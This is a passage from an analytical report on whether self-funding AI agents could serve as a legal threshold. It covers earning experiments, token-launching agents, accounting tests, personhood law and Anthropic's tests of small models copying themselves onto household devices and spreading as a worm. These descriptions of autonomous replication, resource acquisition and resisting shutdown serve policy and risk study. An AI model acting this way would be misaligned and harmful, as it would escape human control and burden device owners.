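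In mid-June a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any assigned task, so they evidently don't count the $50 job. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* later repeated a claim from social media that five of the agents had shut down while sami supported itself. The researchers' record, which ends in mid-June, contradicts this for the first twelve weeks. All six agents ran on the researchers' money throughout that period, first the $600 each and then the allowance.

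Commercial services built on the same idea report similar failures. Build or Die (2026) publishes a list of dead agents, including one that ran for 950 cycles without attracting a single caller. On Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, the maker of a similar service said that 13 of its first 23 agents had died. One had spent $11 a day on inference and lasted less than a week. Another built 35 browser games to try to earn money. The other ten agents were still alive, but they may have been running on the free credit the service gives new users rather than on earnings.

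Qu and colleagues mention a more successful agent, which reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They don't say what it cost to run, so it can't count as self-funding either. They conclude that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods is limited.

Better models may change this. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs found that a small shop run by Claude did better after they gave it newer models, new instructions and more tools. But the two companies had set up the shop, whereas an agent without a sponsor would first have to find something to sell and someone to buy it.

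### Copying on a fixed budget

If an agent can't earn enough to pay for its server, starting copies of itself only uses up its money sooner. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) shows this with a simulation. The paper's program, EternalSeedBox, rents a server with Bitcoin and uses it to share openly licensed videos. Every 12 hours, it follows fixed rules to decide whether to extend the lease, start a child on another server, or send its remaining money to a healthier server before its own lease expires.

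The first simulation started with one server, €10,000 and no income. Within 25 simulated days there were 33 servers running, and by day 153 there were none. A server costs €98 a month, so €10,000 pays for about 102 months of server time. That would run a single server that never copied itself for more than eight years, but 33 servers for only about three months.

In a second simulation with regular income, the fleet mostly stayed between 40 and 80 servers for 510 days. But the researchers had set the payments at ten times the rent, partly because their simulated payment network lost about half of all transfers. They describe this run as a test of the machinery under favourable conditions, and whether real users would pay remains untested.

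In this simulation, selection favoured agents that spent sooner, whereas Conway Research relies on it to favour agents that earn. Servers that kept smaller reserves started children about 50% faster while money was coming in, and those that kept larger reserves survived the lean periods no better.

EternalSeedBox also shows a problem with a law based on self-funding alone. Its rules don't need a language model. If its users did pay, an ordinary file-sharing program would fall under the law, even though it can't invent a new way to earn money when the old one fails.

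### Spore.fun and the token buyers

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched in December 2024, gave its agents a quicker way to raise money. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token when it was created and promoted the token on the social network X. If the token reached a valuation of $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If the token didn't reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself.

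In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment by collecting 17,214 posts from the original agent, tracing transactions on the blockchain and interviewing two of the core developers. They counted 13 descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held $114,072, and its token had a market value of $1.1 million.

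That valuation is the latest token price multiplied by the number of tokens, not the agent's income. If there are a billion tokens and someone pays a twentieth of a cent for one, the valuation is $500,000. Spore.fun therefore let agents reproduce because buyers were excited about them, regardless of what the agents had earned. Hu and Rong found that two of the children, Adam and Eve, drew large sums from speculators as soon as their tokens appeared.

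Other traders soon learned to exploit the launches. These "snipers", some of them automated, watched the wallets that paid for new children and bought the first tokens before ordinary buyers could. The developers responded with patches, including one that spread the launch money over seven candidate tokens and a later one that abandoned any launch that looked suspicious. Hu and Rong credit the developers' intervention with keeping the later generations alive, so Spore.fun is weak evidence that the agents could adapt on their own.

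In other ways, the agents were also less independent than the project's rules suggested. They ran inside secure hardware that kept even the machine's owner from reading their keys, but the developers had a kill switch, and X could suspend the accounts the agents used to promote their tokens.

The original Spore.fun agent has the best claim to have paid for its own server. The project was designed to pay for hosting from each agent's token money, and Hu and Rong report that this worked. But they don't publish the agent's income alongside its running costs, and such accounts would leave out the developers' labour, which kept the experiment going. Judging by its wallet, the agent could probably pay its hosting bill, but it may not have earned the money by doing anything useful.

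Payments to these agents fall into three kinds. The $50 for sami's bot was payment for work. A tip to Fortune Cat would be a gift, and gifts can be large. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the chatbot Truth Terminal $50,000 in Bitcoin. Most of the money in Spore.fun's tokens was speculation by buyers who hoped to resell them at a higher price.

The kinds overlap in practice. Someone who pays $5 for an AI's essays may want the essays or may just want to keep the experiment going. Promoting a token on X takes effort, and some buyers may find it entertaining. But the Automaton's constitution would probably rule out Spore.fun's method, because a token whose early buyers profit only if later ones pay more is hard to describe as honest work.

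Speculation around the Automaton may have made money for its founder, Wen. Nancy reports that fans launched a token called CONWAY, which was briefly worth more than $11 million before it fell sharply. The token was supposed to pass part of its trading fees to Wen. If it did, people betting on self-supporting agents were helping to fund Wen, who was paying for the agents.

Income from work is the best evidence that an agent can keep earning, because satisfied customers may come back, while a craze for a token can end in a week. But a law that counted only such income would not cover the agent with $114,072 in its wallet. At OpenLife's allowance of $15 a day, that money would last more than 20 years if it kept its value.

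## Net self-funding as a legal threshold

To use self-funding as a legal threshold, lawmakers need a rule for deciding whether an agent covers its own costs. Qu and colleagues offer a starting point in their paper on self-sovereign agents, posted in March 2026 and revised in April. They wrote it to analyse a risk, not to propose a statute, but lawmakers could borrow their definition, scale of independence and formula.

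### The definition and its four levels

In their definition, a self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that can plan, decide and act online without people taking part in its operation. It has four properties:

- operational independence, meaning that it works without real-time human oversight;
- resource autonomy, meaning that it obtains and spends enough money or computing power to continue without a fixed human sponsor;
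- persistence, meaning that it can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability, meaning that it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues' threshold is close to METR's definition of ARA, but it requires a system to make enough money to cover its costs, whereas METR asked only whether the system could make money.

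An agent gains these properties in stages. At level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, servers and money, and can shut the agent down. At level 2, the agent controls its own funds and covers its costs, although its host can still switch it off. At level 3, it starts copies on other hosts faster than anyone takes them down. At level 4, it also rewrites its own strategies and code, tests the changes and keeps the ones that work, and its developer no longer directs it.

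Real agents may not reach these levels in order. The hypothetical agent on 20 stolen office computers has spread across many hosts without earning anything, so it has the main ability of level 3 without having reached level 2. The Automaton that wrote proposals with no recipient never reached level 2, partly because it didn't change a failing strategy, and Qu and colleagues place that kind of adaptation at level 4. A law that borrowed the scale should therefore test for each property separately.

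### The break-even condition

Level 2 is the stage at which money decides the matter. An agent reaches it when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, and E[R] is its expected revenue, the average of the possible amounts weighted by their probabilities. The terms on the right are costs over the same period. C_inf covers inference, C_tool covers outside tools and paid software services, C_cloud covers rented computers and storage, C_tx covers cryptocurrency transaction fees, and C_retry covers spending on failed attempts.

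The cost headings overlap because the bill for model calls covers both useful and wasted calls. A bookkeeper who enters the whole bill under inference and then adds a figure for retries counts the wasted calls twice. A statute could avoid this by requiring only a figure for total spending.

Because the threshold uses expected income, an agent can meet it and still run out of money. Suppose an agent spends $24 a day and has a 1% chance each day of landing a $2,500 job. Its expected income is $25 a day, so it passes. But it has about a 37% chance of going 100 days without a job, and by then it will have spent $2,400. Without reserves of that size, it could not keep running. A court would also have trouble applying the test, because it could see only what the agent actually earned, which might be nothing.

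Averages may also explain why the two versions of the paper differ. In March, Qu and colleagues cited the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, among studies indicating that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks. In April, they cited the same benchmark to show how rarely agents completed the projects, with a success rate of 2.5% in one reported case. These claims can both be true, because an agent that completes 2.5% of the $200 jobs it tries earns $5 per attempt on average, and makes a profit if an attempt costs less than that. Real clients, however, would soon stop hiring an agent that fails 39 jobs out of 40. The success rate comes from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, but the April version notes that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together, and better models don't solve that problem. A regulator who wanted to apply the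 formula before a model's release would therefore have no ready-made test.

### One agent, several sets of accounts

Take an agent that costs $24 a day to run, the same dollar an hour that Segerie used. It spends $15 on inference, $2 on tools, $4 on its server, $1 on transaction fees and $2 on failed attempts. On an ordinary day it earns $10, so it loses $14. The agent is nowhere near supporting itself, yet each of these changes to the accounts produces a surplus:

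| Accounts | Income | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary day, with every cost at full price | $10 | $24 | −$14 |
| The host gives $15 of free credit, and the accounts leave it out | $10 | $9 | +$1 |
| The agent's tokens rise in value by $20, and the rise counts as income | $30 | $24 | +$6 |
| The period is 90 days and includes one extra job worth $1,500 | $2,400 | $2,160 | +$240 |
| A second agent pays for $15 of the inference | $10 | $9 | +$1 |

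The free credit is a subsidy, and the agent will lose $14 a day again when the host withdraws it. The gain on the tokens needs only a 2% rise in a $1,000 holding. It could vanish the next morning, and the agent can't pay a server bill with it until somebody buys the tokens. If the agent moves its inference bill to a second agent with no income, the two together still lose $14 a day.

Lengthening the measurement period can move the agent above the self-funding threshold, and lengthening it further can move the agent back below. Over the 30 days before the big job, the agent loses $420. Over 90 days that include the job, it gains $240. Over 180 days with no second job of that size, it loses $1,020.

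These examples make the agent look more independent than it is, which would suit a founder promoting a project. An operator trying to stay outside a law would want the reverse. Suppose the agent earned $30 a day and made a real surplus of $6. Its developer could charge it a licence fee of $10 a day and report a loss of $4. Qu and colleagues describe a roughly similar arrangement, in which an agent keeps one wallet for its own bills and pays part of any surplus into another that it shares with the developer. Their formula has no term for such payments, so a fee wouldn't count as a cost. But a developer who also sells the agent its inference could get the same result by raising the price of inference. Tax authorities face this problem when companies shift profits between subsidiaries, and they deal with it by asking what an unrelated seller would have charged.

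### A draft test and the choices in it

A statute built on the formula might read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

> An AI agent is self-funding if it meets two conditions. First, it can spend money without a person's approval. Second, over any 90 consecutive days, payments from unconnected people into accounts that it or connected agents control at least equal the market price of everything those agents use to run. Computers that the agents use without the owner's permission count as free. The operator must report the agent within 14 days. If it has no operator, the company hosting it must report.

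The condition about spending without approval excludes ordinary products. Firms want their customer-service bots to earn more than they cost, so a break-even test alone would cover most successful commercial AI. Qu and colleagues likewise require a level 2 agent to control its own funds.

The term "connected agents" determines whose accounts the test includes, and it is harder to apply than it looks. Qu and colleagues describe three ways in which a family of copies could hold money: a separate wallet for each, one wallet shared with the developer, or the two-wallet arrangement. An inspector has one set of accounts to examine if the wallet is shared, but with separate wallets must find out which agents started which and which pay one another's bills. The test was meant to replace counting copies, but it still requires inspectors to trace them.

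The 90-day period is a compromise. In the April version of their paper, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to earn continuously, and that profit in a narrow line of work or in occasional bursts is enough. An agent that can switch itself off between jobs costs almost nothing while it waits, so a full-year test could miss one that makes a profit for three months and then loses money on a new idea. A shorter period would cover agents that had one lucky week. Any period also delays the law's response. With 90 days of accounts and 14 days to report, an authority might first hear of an agent 104 days after it became profitable. By then, the profitable agent in the earlier growth calculation, which took about three weeks to pay for each new copy, would have grown to a population of about 30.

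Subsidies are the most awkward part of the threshold to define. If the law counts only cash, an agent running on free credit qualifies as self-funding. If it prices everything at market rates, an agent running on stolen computers appears to operate at a heavy loss and falls outside the threshold. The draft counts gifts as costs but prices stolen computers at zero, because a sponsor can end the agent's operation by withdrawing support, while the owners of stolen computers don't know they are providing any. An agent running on stolen computers then has no costs to cover and meets the threshold even if it earns nothing.

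The draft leaves open whether a gift from a stranger is a payment. Marc Andreessen's $50,000 for Truth Terminal would run the $24-a-day agent for more than five and a half years. If gifts count, one donor could make an agent meet the threshold, but if they don't, an agent could run on donations for years without meeting it. Lawmakers could avoid the question by extending the law to any agent that holds a year's running costs, here $8,760, and can spend it without anyone's approval. This would cover the original Spore.fun agent, whether its money came from work, gifts or speculation. It would also be easier to check than income, since an inspector would need only one balance and a rough estimate of costs, though an operator could spread the money over many wallets. Neither test would count the developers' unpaid repairs unless the law put a price on them. At $50 an hour, one hour a week would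 add about $7 a day to the agent's costs.

Finally, the draft makes the hosting company responsible for reporting. The model's provider knows the inference bill and the host knows the rent, but only the operator knows which payments into the wallet came from customers, and in the worrying case the operator has gone. The host could then report that an unattended server's bills are still being paid, but it would have to guess whether the agent makes a profit.

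### Whose money it is

Under US law, an agent almost certainly doesn't own the revenue that the formula attributes to it. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't hold rights or duties, and a standard summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, the $50 that a client paid for sami's bot would belong to the researchers or their institution.

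Several states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) quotes the first two. Idaho's 2022 law forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects, and Utah's 2024 law forbids its government bodies to grant or recognise it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and describes four as enacted bans, adding North Dakota and Tennessee. That overstates North Dakota's law because, according to Liebman, legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill in 2023 and left a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law of April 2026, as summarised in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, also defines the term, and it excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines of any type. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes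 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

None of this changes much in practice, because AI had no right to own anything before. It also doesn't settle who owns the money. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin address property directly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Everything an AI system generates or manages would go to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation".

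For a company running its own model, that is one person. For the lone agent, it could be the developer or the sponsor who abandoned it, and the bill doesn't rank them. Both might claim a wallet with $114,072 in it, but if they faced a lawsuit, both would more likely disown it, because the bill also makes the owner or user who directed the AI responsible for any harm it causes. The bill may never become law. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported on 9 November that the state's lawmakers were unlikely to pass AI rules before their December deadline.

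Ownership affects how a threshold must be worded. If everything an agent earns belongs to its sponsor, a law about "the agent's own earnings" would apply to nothing. The draft above therefore refers to accounts the agent controls. A sponsor may legally own the contents of a self-custody wallet and still be unable to spend them without the key.

### Companies without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued for more than a decade that software could get most of the benefits of ownership without becoming a legal person. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that Bitcoin lets a program take payments and pay its bills without a bank, so it could function as its own business. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business, are called members. Bayern proposed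 giving the software an LLC with no members.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, its internal rule book, under which it does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's equipment, and any rights over it, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

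The company that remains is a legal person, so it can own money, sign contracts, sue and open a bank account, but the software that makes its decisions still owns nothing.

The last step is the doubtful one. Under a model act that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The act lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot override. Bayern notes that this rule is not on the list and concludes that the founder can waive it. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, replied that courts would not let such a company continue, even if a literal reading of the statute allows it.

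Bayern offers two ways around the objection. The founder can create two companies and make each the sole member of the other, so that neither ever lacks a member. Or the founder can keep human members but set voting rules so demanding that the members could never in practice overrule the software. Only one state would need to allow this, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that formed it. These arrangements make it hard to rely on courts alone to prevent a company run by software. Legislatures could prevent one by repealing the provisions involved, as Bayern agrees.

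AI Frontiers notes that the laws against AI personhood don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. A clause in Idaho's law, reprinted in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, protects the status of business entities the state recognised before July 2022. The Ohio bill would go further by cancelling any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director, manager "or similar role". Bayern's operating agreement appoints nobody, but a court would probably decide that software whose choices bind the company has a similar role.

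A self-funding test would be easier to apply to a company than to a bare wallet, because a company has a name, a registered address and one set of books. Bayern suggests that a state could let such companies operate only if they pay a yearly fee, accept legal papers electronically and satisfy court judgments. The state could also ask for annual accounts. Operators who want to avoid the law would not register a company, and they could still use a wallet, which needs no registration.

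### Freezing the money and the liability shield

Qu and colleagues suggest three remedies for harm caused by an agent that no one controls any longer. Courts could freeze or seize its funds. The law could give it a limited legal personality, enough to be sued, fined and ordered to stop, and could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. People who materially helped or profited from its deployment could also remain liable, especially if they left out legally required safeguards.

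Freezing the funds would work against a self-funding agent because it soon stops if it can't pay its host. But Qu and colleagues write that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the payment network. A court would need the wallet's key, and Bayern suggests getting it by breaking into the system that runs the software. Stablecoins are easier to freeze because the company that issues them can often block an address. Neither method would stop an agent running on stolen computers, because it doesn't need money.

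Limited legal personality would let a victim sue the agent, but the victim probably wouldn't collect much. An agent that just meets the break-even condition has almost nothing left over, and one with a surplus of $1 a day would need more than 27 years to pay a $10,000 judgment. Compensation would therefore have to come from the insurance or bond, but the premium would be a new running cost that might push the agent back below break-even. *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument* (Brensing, 2026) takes a related approach that uses a two-tier corporate structure to provide limited personhood.

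The scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, cited in AI Frontiers, have argued that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could also help the law hold them to account. An agent with goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so it would have a reason to avoid fines. AI Frontiers also gives the main counterargument, that the same rights could help a rogue agent build up wealth and power lawfully, which is a serious drawback for a threshold concerned with resource acquisition.

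The most common objection to giving agents legal personality is that it would shield the people who deploy them. A company could put a risky agent in a legal shell with $100 in it, take the profits and leave victims to sue the shell. Qu and colleagues raise this objection against full personhood, so they want deployers to stay liable. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of the Ohio bill, told Route Fifty that courts must be able to blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). A Kentucky legislator is proposing a similar rule for criminal cases, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

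The 2026 forum post *can ai be conscious in ohio* replies that existing law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. Bayern's reading of company law partly supports this. An LLC protects its members from liability for what the company does, but it doesn't protect people from liability for their own negligence, so a designer who releases an unreasonably dangerous agent can still be sued. However, Bayern has also suggested that future statutes might treat harm by the software as the company's act and not the designer's, to encourage developers to register their agents. That change would create the shield that Claggett fears. A state could limit the protection to registered agents with enough insurance, but anyone suing over an unregistered agent would still have to find its sponsor first.

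## Falling running costs and replication on cheap home devices

The cost of running a model of any given ability drops every year, so a test that compares an agent's income with its costs can give a different result later even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured how fast the price of reaching particular scores on six benchmarks (standard tests for models) fell as cheaper models came out. Its *LLM inference price trends* reports that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. For other target scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI is less sure that those will continue. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's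 *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall of 5-fold to 10-fold per year.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measure. Epoch AI measures the price per token. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens before it answers, the cost of the task falls only by half. Erol and colleagues, whose results *The Price of Progress* cites, instead measured the "cost-of-pass", roughly the expected cost of a correct answer. It fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a harder contest. Hard problems probably still need models that reason at length, so cheaper tokens save less on them.

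A price also includes the seller's profit. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that prices for openly licensed models fell less than prices overall, and more evenly. It suggests that cheap open models may have pushed the owners of closed models to charge less. Whatever part of the fall this explains can't continue once those owners have given up their profit margins.

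The most recent figure is a March 2026 forecast by the consultancy Gartner (2026). Gartner expects running a model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights) to cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, a fall of only about 1.6-fold per year. This forecast is for a model of fixed size, whereas the other researchers' figures are for a fixed level of ability. A forecast of providers' costs isn't strictly comparable with past prices, but the gap between Gartner's figure and the others suggests that much of the saving comes from small models becoming able to do what only large ones could do before.

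The choice of rate makes a big difference to how soon an agent's inference would cost a sixth as much:

| What the rate measures | Fall per year | Time for a sixfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest target | 900-fold | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold | 6 months |
| Cost-of-pass, MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest target | 9-fold | 10 months |
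| *The Price of Progress* | 5-fold to 10-fold | 9 to 13 months |
| Cost-of-pass, AIME 2024 | 3.23-fold | 18 months |
| Gartner, model of fixed size | about 1.6-fold | nearly 4 years |

### The $24-a-day agent at $4 a day

The agent in the earlier accounts cost $24 a day to run and earned $10, so it lost $14 a day. If all its costs fall sixfold, it costs $4 a day and gains $6. It does the same jobs for the same customers with the same code, but it now meets the draft test for self-funding, and its operator has to report it. It can also now save the $50 needed to start another copy in a little over eight days. If the costs fall at a constant percentage rate over a year, the agent breaks even after about six months.

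Assuming a sixfold fall in every cost is generous, though, because inference accounts for only $15 of the $24. If only inference becomes six times cheaper, the agent still costs $11.50 a day and loses $1.50. If the $2 it spends on failed attempts falls at the same rate, since most of that is wasted inference, the total is $9.83 and the agent gains 17 cents. Even with free inference, it would pay $7 a day for tools, its server and transaction fees. Cheaper models can therefore bring this agent to about break-even, but a comfortable surplus would also require cheaper servers and tools, or more income.

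Other ways of writing the threshold have the same problem. The alternative rule, which covers agents that hold a year's running costs, would have applied from $8,760 before the sixfold fall in costs and from $1,460 after it. An agent that held $2,000 throughout would come under the law only because running costs fell.

A fixed dollar threshold has the opposite problem, because it stops covering agents once their running costs fall far enough. Suppose a law covers any agent that spends more than $20 a day. It would cover this agent at $24 a day but not at $4, even though $24 would then pay for six agents. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but would have to decide whether to follow the 3-fold rate or the 900-fold one.

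### Competition and the price of the best models

The agent's competitors can also buy cheap inference. If they cut their prices sixfold, the agent's income falls from $10 a day to $1.67. With costs of $4 a day, it then loses $2.33 a day, a sixth of its old loss. It covers its costs only if its income falls by no more than a factor of 2.5.

How far income would fall depends on its source. Any firm with a cheap model can write product descriptions, so the price of that work should fall with the cost. Income from gifts, token speculation and blackmail isn't tied to the price of inference in this way. Falling costs therefore help an agent with that kind of income more than one that earns money through honest work, which is a concern for a test meant to identify dangerous agents.

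Customers may also come to expect better work than last year's model can do. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that much of the newest models' progress comes from longer reasoning, which adds a cost to every use that a developer can't spread over more customers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this cost can be significant in the short run but is unlikely to last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability drops quickly.

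An agent selling its work could face both effects. The ability it bought last year becomes cheap, and so does the work it can do with it. To offer something customers can't get for almost nothing, it has to keep moving to newer, more expensive models. Gartner likewise expects that falling token costs will not make the most capable models widely accessible.

Unlike earning money, installing software on another machine doesn't get harder when competitors lower their prices. Unless defenders make the task harder, a model that is good enough for it this year will be good enough next year, when equally capable models will be cheaper to run or smaller. An agent that only has to spread, not earn money, therefore benefits fully from this trend.

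### Anthropic's experiments with small models

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for risky behaviour, studied how close small models are to spreading in this way. Zhou and Freeman published the results on 12 October 2026. They asked whether a model could find poorly secured household devices, install itself, run there and keep spreading without human help. They considered devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet.

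Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Anyone can download a small open model, however, and no company controls where it runs.

The researchers ran a version of Google's open model Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters on 15 TV boxes, which they bought for about $55 each. A model that size takes up about 52 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, so each ran a small piece of the model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

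At that speed, an agent that writes 200 tokens per step takes eight and a half minutes for each step and about 14 hours for a 100-step job. The hardware cost $825 in total. Boxes in 15 different homes would have to exchange their results over the internet, which would probably be even slower.

This set-up also makes copies harder to count. Twenty agents can share one set of weights, and here one running model is split across 15 machines, so police who seized one machine would have a fifteenth of a copy.

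A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Zhou and Freeman regard this ability to work out how to use an unfamiliar machine as the main difference from ordinary malware, which lacks it. The ability is a form of adaptation under the ARA definition, and a fairly small model already has it.

Small models also did better when they left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that the first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time and the best later generation 84%. Better notes could improve the agents without anyone paying to train a stronger model, though only at a task they could already do nearly half the time.

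In the last experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud computers behind a firewall to behave like Android devices and planted an AI worm on one of them. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human input. This one had to complete the whole chain of finding the other machines, copying itself to them and getting a working model running on each.

GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that finished, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, this result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. In their summary, Zhou and Freeman extend the finding to "GLM-5.2 and stronger models". Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. AISI scored each stage of replication separately, which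 hid the same weakness.

No single model did all of this. The model on the TV boxes didn't spread, and GLM-5.2 ran on other hardware. A replicator running on household devices would need a model as skilled as GLM-5.2 but small enough to run on them.

### The critics' case and the forecast

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, argued that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He pointed out that Anthropic's own testing software launched the agents, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate the headline claim. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor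 at the Wharton business school, saw the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

The objection that the agent was following instructions is the weakest of these. METR's agents were also following instructions in 2023, and an agent that spreads only when told to is still dangerous because a criminal could give the same order.

The missing login is more serious, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that it makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. Actual success would depend on how well the devices are protected, and some are protected very badly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, notes that the Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked machines, included more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. Many such boxes were therefore open to attack, though this doesn't show that a small model could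 have found the way in.

The most damaging point against the headline is that none of the emulated devices had room for the model that controlled the worm, so the researchers hosted it on another server. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, whereas Anthropic warns that a replicator on home devices would have no such central off switch. The critics are right that the experiment showed GLM-5.2 could manage the sequence of tasks, but not that it could survive on the machines it reached.

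Anthropic's warning about household devices rests on a forecast. Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open models had improved and estimated that, at the same pace, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate. No small model had reached that level in the October experiments, but at the start of December it was still too early to call the forecast wrong, with a few weeks left in the year.

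Even if a small model matches GLM-5.2 by the forecast date, it will have passed a simplified test on machines without logins. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". The falling price of a given level of ability supports the general direction of the forecast, since it reflects small models catching up with large ones. It is much weaker evidence for the date, because prices fall at very different rates for different tasks.

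### How fast and how large

A replicator of this kind would probably be slow. The researchers expect each copy to take a day or more, and the number of infected devices to double every few days. At three days per doubling, 15 infected devices would become about two million in 51 days, if nobody intervened and there were enough vulnerable devices.

That is slow for a computer worm, but the network could still grow to Kimwolf's size and stay there for more than seven weeks before the 104 days in the draft law's self-funding test were up.

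All those devices would provide little computing power. Stanciuc reports the researchers' estimate that a network as large as Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100s, which are data-centre chips. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 40 of them cost $1,920 a day. An agent with money would do far better to rent the chips. Hijacked TV boxes make sense mainly for an agent that has no money or wants to be hard to remove.

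This weakens the fear that such a network would soon build itself a stronger successor, since 40 chips are far too few to train a leading model. Getting rid of the network would still be a problem. Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), advises people to harden their systems but also to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

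### When device owners pay for the electricity

In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers bought the TV boxes and paid to run them. If an agent took over boxes in people's homes, the owners would pay. If the extra work made each box draw another 5 watts and electricity cost 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, each household would pay about 72 cents more a month, which few people would notice. Across two million homes, the total would be $48,000 a day, or 25 times the cost of renting the same computing power.

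None of that money passes through the agent's accounts. The agent has no server bill and buys no inference, and if it never earns anything, it doesn't need a wallet. The draft statute deliberately counts such an agent as self-funding, but that classification then depends entirely on the agent's lack of permission, and measuring its income adds nothing.

Counting the market price of the agent's computers as an expense doesn't help much either. At the rental price above, the computing power of 15 TV boxes is worth about one and a half cents a day. One $5 sale, like the book of essays that sami sold, would cover nearly a year of that. At market prices, an agent that might appear to run at a heavy loss on stolen office computers could appear to break even on stolen TV boxes with very little income.

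Costs this low also create a problem with harmless agents. Suppose a hobbyist puts a very small model on an old TV box at home and lets it keep its own wallet and collect tips. At the same electricity price, running it for 90 days costs $2.16. A single $5 tip makes the agent self-funding, and the hobbyist then has 14 days to report it to the authorities.

The law could exclude the hobbyist by covering only agents that earn or spend a minimum amount, such as $1,000 in 90 days, but it would then need a separate rule for computers taken without permission. Otherwise it would miss the agents that most need covering, such as one that runs on two million stolen boxes and earns and spends nothing. No minimum could cover that agent and exclude the hobbyist's, because the hobbyist's agent handles more money.

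Such a rule would also need someone other than a hosting company to notice the agent. The draft's fallback is a report from the host, but here the hosts are households that don't know they are running the agent. Internet providers are better placed to notice it. A spreading model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, and Anthropic's researchers suggest that providers could detect this and quarantine infected customers. Providers wouldn't need to know whether the agent had earned any money.

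## A worm that adapts to each machine and runs on stolen computers

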